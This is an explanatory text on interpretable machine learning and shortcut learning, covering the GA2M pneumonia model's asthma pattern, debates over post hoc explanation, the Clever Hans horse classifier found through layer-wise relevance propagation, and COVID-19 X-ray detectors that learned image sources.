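Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model. It replaces the fixed weights of logistic regression with curves. They also included terms for pairs of inputs, and called the result a GA2M:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant and x_j is the patient's value for feature j. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when death and survival are equally likely and negative when survival is more likely. Anyone can plot f_j as a curve, such as risk against age, and f_ij as a coloured grid, such as risk against age and cancer. The training program fits the single-feature curves first and then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the version that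 Microsoft now distributes, work the same way.

The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Each patient had 46 features, taken from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The GA2M used all 46 features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. On 4,352 held-out patients it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model nearly matched them.

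The GA2M had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The rule-based system had no rule about chest pain, so reading its rules had revealed only some of the patterns the networks could have learned. The GA2M's curves also showed oddities in the data. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120.

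### Why a true prediction can be bad advice

The model estimates how likely patients are to die given the treatment that such patients usually receive. To decide whether to admit someone, a doctor needs to know what difference admission would make:

P(death if sent home) − P(death if admitted), for patients with the same features.

Suppose that 8% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. If doctors admit all of them, the data will show only the 8% death rate. The model will predict 8%, which is accurate until a hospital uses it to justify sending asthmatic patients home. More records from the same hospitals would not help, because they would not include asthmatic patients who stayed at home either. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain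 heart condition. Its records cannot show what would happen without the aspirin.

A held-out test set does not expose the problem, because its patients received the same treatment as those in the training set. The model even scores better on the test if it learns that asthma lowers the risk.

Whether the pattern is a fault therefore depends on how people use the model. An insurer forecasting deaths and costs does not intend to change anyone's treatment, so asthmatic patients will continue to receive intensive care, and the unedited model will give better forecasts than an edited one. In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model "correct for actuarial use" but says that it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

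### Changing a term by hand

Because the terms simply add up, an expert can change one and leave the others alone. Take an invented patient with asthma whose constant and other terms add up to −2.1. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts total log-odds s into a probability:

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35, as learned | −2.45 | 7.9% |
| 0, effect removed | −2.10 | 10.9% |
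| +0.35, effect reversed | −1.75 | 14.8% |

A hospital that sent home everyone with a risk below 10% would send this patient home under the original model, but not after either edit.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets experts make such edits by adjusting the model's curves on a screen. With a physician, they used it on an additive model of the same pneumonia data and set the effect of asthma to zero. They called this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk.

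The team also changed the curve for age. The model predicted that risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The drop may have been an accident of having so few very old patients in the data, or people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence, so the team raised the risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly classified two survivors among them as deaths. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Because an edit made for safety can lower the test score, we can't tell a sensible edit from a harmful one by the score alone.

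Experts also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. It gave lower scores to people with very little debt relative to their income. Five found this plausible, because such people may have little experience with loans, but two of them removed the pattern anyway. One did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant liked GAM Changer but warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and lets users reverse it, which helps an auditor find out who changed what, but not whether the change was right.

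### What an edit can miss

Other features may reflect part of the same effect. Wheezing is among the 46 features, and people with asthma often wheeze. If the model had split the effect into −0.20 for asthma and −0.15 for wheezing, setting the asthma term to zero would still leave a wheezing asthmatic patient with a reduction of 0.15, which may come from the same intensive treatment. A term for a pair of features that includes asthma could also preserve the effect.

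Deleting asthma from the data before training would make this worse, because training would then shift more of asthma's effect onto wheezing and other related features. Caruana therefore recommends keeping the feature during training, so that its own term absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and then editing that term. He gives the same advice for race and gender. This addresses the weakness of Amazon's hiring tool, which could infer gender from other details, but only to the extent that the feature's own term absorbs the effect. GAM Changer helps by listing the features on which the patients affected by an edit differ most from everyone else. When the team edited the curve for the oldest patients, gender came near the top of the list, because more women live to that age.

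The curves are also not unique. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models can predict about equally well yet show quite different patterns. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their curves would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model. An expert who approves one set of curves has therefore checked only what that model computes, not how the disease works.

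The model also cannot supply the right replacement value. Its asthma term shows exactly how asthma changes the prediction, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could explain why asthma lowers the predicted risk. Even with that explanation, neither 0 nor +0.35 is based on evidence about patients who stayed at home. Choosing a value requires causal knowledge, from a trial or a careful study of patients who received different care.

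### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The 1990s team gave up accuracy for a model they could read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this sacrifice is usually unnecessary. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterward.

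Rudin first addresses accuracy, and finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by correcting the data, which they could do because they understood the results.

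Another example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

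A computer found the three rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching through all possible lists is hard, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computing and more expert time than black boxes. Rudin suggests that limited data usually allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and that a set that large probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

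The second part of Rudin's argument is that an explanation of a black box may not be faithful to it. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. Even an explanation that reproduces every answer may use different features to do so. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica's explanation would then be unfaithful, although COMPAS's results could still differ between racial groups.

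Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates the ban so that the organisation using the black box would have to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

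### Replies in defence of post hoc explanation

Rudin's argument about faithfulness shows that a simplified explanation must leave something out or get something wrong, but the explanation may still be right about the point that matters. If the 1990s team had switched the asthma entry and seen the predicted risk rise or fall, they would have learned a true fact about the network without reproducing the rest of it. They could have tested all 46 features this way, and might have found the chest pain pattern too. Testing combinations would have been harder, since there are 1,035 pairs and many more groups of three. Rudin also accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed one X-ray classifier's reliance on a mark from portable scanners. The COVID-19 detectors that recognised where an X-ray came from used a similar shortcut.

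*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave only its answer. The highlighting made them more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

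Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in some studies, explanations made people rely too much on the system or worsened the combined performance of people and system. They suggest remedies such as requiring doctors to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

This defence answers the claim that post hoc explanations are useless, but it is hard to apply to the asthma case. The benefits it cites come mainly from helping doctors recognise wrong predictions, and the low risk predicted for asthmatic patients was correct by the standard of the test set. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect misleading correlations. Their argument is strongest when a doctor is deciding whether to accept a particular prediction, and Rudin's when a team is checking a whole model before anyone uses it.

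### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's proposed ban depends on how often interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. Caruana goes further in his talk, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "no longer true for tabular data", meaning data in rows and columns. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly by comparing 16 types of model on 51 datasets. They used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.

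With default settings, EBMs scored 1202, close to XGBoost at 1229. After the researchers tuned each type of model and combined its best versions, EBMs rose to 1292, but the leading neural network reached 1569. That gap implies the network would beat EBMs on about 83% of datasets. The margins were moderate, with the best method for each dataset averaging 14.4% lower error than the tuned EBMs. If error means 1 − AUC, this would raise an AUC of 0.857 to about 0.878.

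Neural networks have since moved further ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network trained in advance on artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It outperforms every other model on the TabArena benchmark, but it does not lead on all medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but worse on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other.

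According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models fall behind mainly when the outcome depends on many features in combination, and they remain competitive on small tables. There is no single best interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no outcomes such as death or survival the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, so a hospital would have to try several models. Researchers are trying to combine neural networks with additive models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a network trained in advance that produces the curves of an additive model.

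This evidence supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable, but not the stronger claim that it has disappeared. The effect of the ban therefore depends on its wording. If an interpretable model has to perform equally well, a black box with a slightly higher AUC would still be allowed. Under a "similar accuracy" standard, regulators would have to decide how large a difference justifies a model that nobody can read. AUC is a poor guide to that decision when the data reflect past treatment, because some of a black box's lead may come from patterns like the asthma rule, which raise the score but which a hospital would want to remove.

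## A horse classifier that read the copyright tag

The asthma rule reflected something true about the patients, and researchers found it by reading the model. Nobody can read an image classifier's rules that way, and image classifiers sometimes rely on patterns unrelated to the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a classifier that identified many pictures of horses by a copyright tag in the corner. Researchers had used the same pictures as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag. Attribution maps exposed the problem, and the case became a standard argument for using them, although later experiments have cast doubt on how much such maps reveal.

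### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. The one that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. Fixed formulas describe the edges in small patches of the image, and a statistical model summarises the patches for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. A linear model then learns a weight for each of the resulting numbers. The other classifier was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC pictures.

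The two classifiers performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network. In hindsight, the Fisher vector classifier's score looks suspicious, because it scored only 47.60% on cows and 49.58% on sheep. But anyone comparing the two models to look for problems would have started with birds, dogs and sheep, where their scores differed most.

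For a picture of a horse and rider, the deep network's attribution map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag with the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and all the tagged pictures came from the same horse-themed website. The website was a confounder because it was the source of both the tags and the horses.

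To test the tag's effect, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. Across the test set, this classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the deep network showed little difference.

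The classifier also used other shortcuts. It recognised many of the other horses by the hurdles at riding competitions, and boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the deep network still found evidence of a boat in the outline of the wreck.

The researchers suggested two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for different parts of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something in the bottom left corner goes with horses. The deep network had already been trained on many animals in ImageNet, including zebras and chestnut horses, so it had useful features before it was trained on the tagged pictures. The researchers did not test these reasons separately, and the deep network also used a shortcut of its own.

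### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

The Clever Hans effect means getting the right answer from an irrelevant cue. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at public shows in Germany in the early 1900s. When asked "What is three times four?", Hans tapped the ground twelve times with his hoof (Center for Inquiry, 2013).

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and von Osten knew the answer. When von Osten did not know the answer, Hans was right only 6% of the time. Von Osten had been unknowingly changing his posture and expression slightly as the taps approached the right number, and Hans had learned to respond to these changes.

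Pfungst's experiment was an intervention test. More shows with the same owner would only have added to the evidence that Hans could count, just as more test pictures from the same website would have added to the evidence that the classifier recognized horses by their appearance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom define the Clever Hans effect formally, and equates it with relying on a shortcut.

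### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides up a score

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the score for a label, such as "horse", and passes it back through the model one layer at a time until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The shares should add up to the score:

Σ R_p = f(z), summed over all pixels p.

At each step, a unit j has some relevance R_j to pass back to the units that feed into it. Let c_ij be what unit i contributed to unit j, typically the output of unit i times the weight of the connection. Unit i then receives a share in proportion to its contribution, added up over all the units it feeds:

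R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k c_kj) · R_j.

Suppose a score of 4 comes from two inputs, a tag that contributes 3 and a horse shape that contributes 1. The tag receives a relevance of 3/(3 + 1) × 4 = 3 and the horse shape receives 1/(3 + 1) × 4 = 1, so three quarters of the evidence for "horse" comes from the tag. In a deeper model, the unit that combines the two might have a relevance of only 2, because other units also contributed to the score. The tag would then receive 1.5 and the horse shape 0.5, and the remaining 2 would go to the other units.

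Negative contributions can produce extreme shares. If the tag contributed 3 and the horse shape −2.9, the sum would be 0.1, and a relevance of 4 would split into 120 and −116. One version of LRP, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the sum before dividing. Adding 0.1 changes the shares to 60 and −58, which are less extreme but no longer add up to 4. Another version, the αβ-rule, divides positive and negative contributions separately. With the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the deep network, it would assign 8 to the tag and −4 to the horse shape. The same model can therefore have quite different maps depending on the rule the researcher picks.

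LRP also differs from maps that show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on a network that played the video game *Breakout*. LRP highlighted the ball, while the other method highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's output most.

In a pinball game, LRP helped explain a counter-intuitive but stable strategy. The network scored better than human players while ignoring the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, never hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty. Someone watching might eventually have worked this out, but the LRP maps showed after a single game that the flippers had no relevance.

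### Sorting thousands of maps

Looking at maps one by one takes too long for a large dataset, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

The program first computes an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinks it to a grid of 20 by 20 values. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The program calculates the eigenvalues of

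L = D − W,

or of a rescaled version of it. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise the structure of such a table, and here the number of zeros equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. In real data a few links usually connect the groups, so the first eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero, and the program looks for the jump.

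For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The maps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. Sorting the original photographs instead of the maps did not separate the tagged pictures, because the tag covers few pixels and the photographs were grouped by overall colours and layout.

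SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so a program had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue border, and the network had learned to treat the border as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the space differently strongly changed the network's output.

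SpRAy cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate strategy. It would put front and side views of a horse into different groups if their maps differed enough, so a person has to decide which groups are a problem. It may also miss a shortcut that the model uses the same way in every picture, since there would be no second group to compare.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Developers now often start from a large model that someone else has trained, as the deep network's developers did with one trained on ImageNet. This helped in the horse case, but if a pretrained model relies on a shortcut, every system built on it may inherit that shortcut.

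Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in models that learn without task labels, including CLIP, which learns by matching images from the internet with their captions. These models turn an image z into a list of numbers φ(z). Two images z and z′ count as similar if the dot product of their lists, φ(z)·φ(z′), is large. Developers can train a small classifier on these lists instead of the images.

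The researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity score among pairs of image parts, one from each image. It calculates an LRP map of each image for every number in the list, multiplies the two images' maps for that number, and adds up the results. Suppose the list has just one number, which is 4 for both images, with 3 coming from a tag and 1 from a horse shape. The similarity is 4 × 4 = 16. The pair of tags accounts for 3 × 3 = 9, the two pairs that match a tag with a horse shape for 3 each, and the pair of horse shapes for 1.

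For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the lower left corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three responded to the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer helped, by adding the logo to every truck picture and by keeping only the fish pictures that contained people:

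| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck figures are the better evidence because the pictures differ only in the logo, and only the model whose map had highlighted the logo showed a clear drop in accuracy. The researchers attribute the shortcuts mainly to how each model learns rather than to flaws in the data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with a caption during training, so CLIP can learn to rely on text even when it is irrelevant to a later task.

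PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, also relied on text. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, it inherited this from CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP using X-rays from two collections. It reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of the writing on them. On the more varied collection, accuracy was only 75.2%, and the detector raised a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The writing may not explain the whole drop, because the other collection contained no COVID-19 patients, so its X-rays were easy to classify by source.

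A model that relies on a shortcut can even get worse when its data improve. One program for factory inspection flagged a product as defective if its picture differed from pictures of sound products. The maps showed that the program also responded to graininess in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed out the graininess, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

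Both faults had simple fixes. Removing the early detectors in CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on trucks with added logos to 85.0%, without lowering it on the original pictures. Once the factory pictures were slightly blurred, the inspection program performed almost the same whichever way they were shrunk. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend fixing the pretrained model itself, because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to find and correct the same shortcut.

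### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

The tag was bright text on a darker background, so a method that highlighted every conspicuous object would have highlighted it whether or not the classifier relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Feature salience* with an experiment modelled on the horse case.

One experiment used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set, with five random initializations and five data splits.

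The networks trained on the first set had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures where the watermark was distributed as in that set, but 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 on both.

The researchers then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods, including both the ε-rule and the αβ-rule of LRP. They compared the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture:

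relative importance = (mean importance in the area) / (mean importance in the picture).

If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the first group. Instead, it was around 2 for all three groups when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps assigned the watermark the most importance for networks that had never seen one in training.

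The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not depend on the network. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed about as well and relied on the watermark just as much. But the ε-rule now assigned the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. A map may therefore fail to show a shortcut, as well as suggest one that does not exist.

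Even a method that ignored conspicuousness would not solve the whole problem. A network trained on the second set may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. Highlighting the watermark would then be correct, but making the network ignore it could reduce the network's accuracy. Clark and colleagues argue that attribution maps cannot distinguish this use of a feature from a shortcut.

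### What remains of the horse finding

The salience experiment does not overturn the finding that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this by removing and pasting the tag, tests that do not depend on any map. Clark and colleagues do, however, undermine the idea that LRP found the tag because it can detect what a model has learned. LRP may just have highlighted something conspicuous that happened to be a shortcut.

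If LRP responded only to the picture, it should have given the same result for both classifiers. In the horse study, however, the deep network's map of the same picture did not highlight the tag, and SpRAy found separate groups of tagged pictures only in the Fisher vector classifier's maps. The rules may account for part of this difference, because the researchers used mainly the ε-rule and a coarser rule for one classifier and the αβ-rule for the other. A fairer test would train two Fisher vector classifiers, one on the original pictures and one on pictures with tags spread evenly over all classes, and compare their maps under the same rule.

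The salience experiment was limited to one type of network and the default settings of each attribution method. The researchers also ignored whether importance was positive or negative, so their measure could not show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Still, other researchers have raised similar doubts by randomising a network's weights and checking whether its maps change. A highlighted tag gives auditors a reason to remove it and run the model again, but they can't rule out a problem just because the map doesn't highlight a tag.

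### Correcting a shortcut

The obvious remedy for a known shortcut is to remove the cue from the training data or collect examples without it. This is difficult when data are scarce or the cue is part of the picture, like the colour of a tissue stain. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut.

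Most of them require group labels, which record each picture's correct class and whether the cue is present. The horse case would have four groups: hor​se pictures with and without a tag, and other pictures with and without a tag.

| Method | What it does | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains only the last layer, on a small set balanced across the groups | Yes |
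| Group DRO | Trains the network to reduce the error of the worst group | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Finds the direction in a layer's output that represents the cue, and suppresses it | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Trains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction | Yes |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited pictures with corrected labels to the training data | No |

Group DRO replaces the usual average error with the error of whichever group is doing worst:

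minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average of L(f(z; θ), y) in group g).

A rare group then matters as much as a common one, so the method can also reduce gaps between groups of people if someone has recorded each person's group.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates CFKD with a network that identifies blond people. The network learns from a collection with few blond men, so it treats being male as evidence against blond hair. An image generator edits a picture of a blond woman until the network changes its answer to "not blond". If the edited picture shows a blond man, the network has responded to the wrong feature. A teacher, either a person or another model, labels the picture "blond" because the hair is still blond. The program then adds the picture to the training data and retrains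 the network. In the horse case, the generator might erase the tag and leave the horse, and the teacher would still label the picture "horse".

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. In one, they pasted a copyright tag onto pictures of faces and made it more or less visible depending on whether the person was smiling. In another, the network had to detect cancer in tissue samples, and could use differences between hospitals' scanners and stains as a shortcut. CFKD did better than the alternatives, including when the researchers did not specify the shortcut.

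Delzer and Bender deliberately compared the methods under hard conditions. They used artificial and real pictures, few training examples, and a cue that almost always matched the label, even in the validation set used to choose each method's settings. They ran every method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The three explanation-based methods generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, and CFKD improved performance most consistently.

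This is encouraging for XAI, but it isn't an independent evaluation of CFKD, because both researchers helped develop it. They also note that earlier benchmarks by other teams, which did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC, gave mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well as the correction methods.

Labelling groups by hand is often infeasible, and in the comparison SpRAy struggled to find them when the features were complex or one group was very small. Small groups also made it hard to choose good settings. If a validation set of 500 pictures includes only five horses without a tag, a single picture changes the measured accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points. CFKD avoids this problem by measuring how often the teacher accepts the edited pictures, but a human teacher can't check many thousands of them. A model can, but training it may require data without the shortcut,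 which developers usually lack.

Another weakness of removing a cue inside the network is that other units may still pick it up. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) proposed removing the cue from the input instead. The method describes each picture as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as edges at particular positions and angles, and calculates how much each pattern contributed to the answer. A developer can then delete the patterns that make up the artefact before the picture reaches the network, so that no unit can respond to them. The developer still has to recognise which patterns are artefacts, which is easy for a copyright tag but much harder for a faint difference between two hospitals' scanners.

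## COVID-19 detectors that recognised where an X-ray came from

Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the misleading copyright tag, so the classifier needed other cues for the rest. Many early COVID-19 detectors could rely on a single shortcut, the source of the X-ray, because all their positive images came from one source and all their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that detectors trained on such data owed most of their performance to shortcuts. They examined the same detectors with attribution maps, generated images and intervention tests, so their study also shows what each kind of evidence can establish.

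### Positives from the web, negatives from one hospital

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were in short supply, and researchers hoped neural networks could detect the disease from chest X-rays. Few X-rays of infected patients were public, so several teams took their positive examples from an online collection of images found in scientific publications and on websites, and their negative examples from older hospital archives.

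DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this kind of dataset. It had 408 positive X-rays from 262 patients, all from the online collection, and 112,120 negative X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They used it to train DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that some of the published detectors also used. Because models trained from the same published instructions can differ by chance, the team built and audited hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

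The source of the images was a confounder that matched the label perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the images or the position of the patient's shoulders, could reveal the label. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) describes similar mistakes by other teams, who used X-rays of children as negative examples and produced detectors that learned to recognise children.

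### What a model gains by identifying the source

Suppose a model ignores the disease and simply gives every image from source A a higher score than every image from source B. Let a be the share of positive images that come from A, and b the share of negative images that do. The model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one if the positive comes from A and the negative from B. If both come from the same source, they tie, which counts as half:

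AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b).

In the COVID-19 data, a = 1 and b = 0, so the AUC is 1. Even a model that mistook the source of 1% of the images would score 0.99. In a hospital that takes all its X-rays the same way, every image appears to come from the same source, so a = b and the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The model would also give everyone in that hospital the same score. It would miss every infected patient if the hospital's images resembled the NIH archive, and flag every patient as infected if the images resembled the online collection.

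### The pneumonia precedent

The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals partly by a metal token had a less extreme version of this problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

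Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positive images and 20.1% of the negative ones in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data. These shares give an AUC of 0.857 for a model that uses only the hospital. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images when they ranked patients by hospital alone.

A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the combined test set. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

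The researchers then changed the training data to test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

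As the hospital predicted the label more strongly, the network did better on its own test set and worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The same happened when the NIH had the higher rate. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the internal score is clear.

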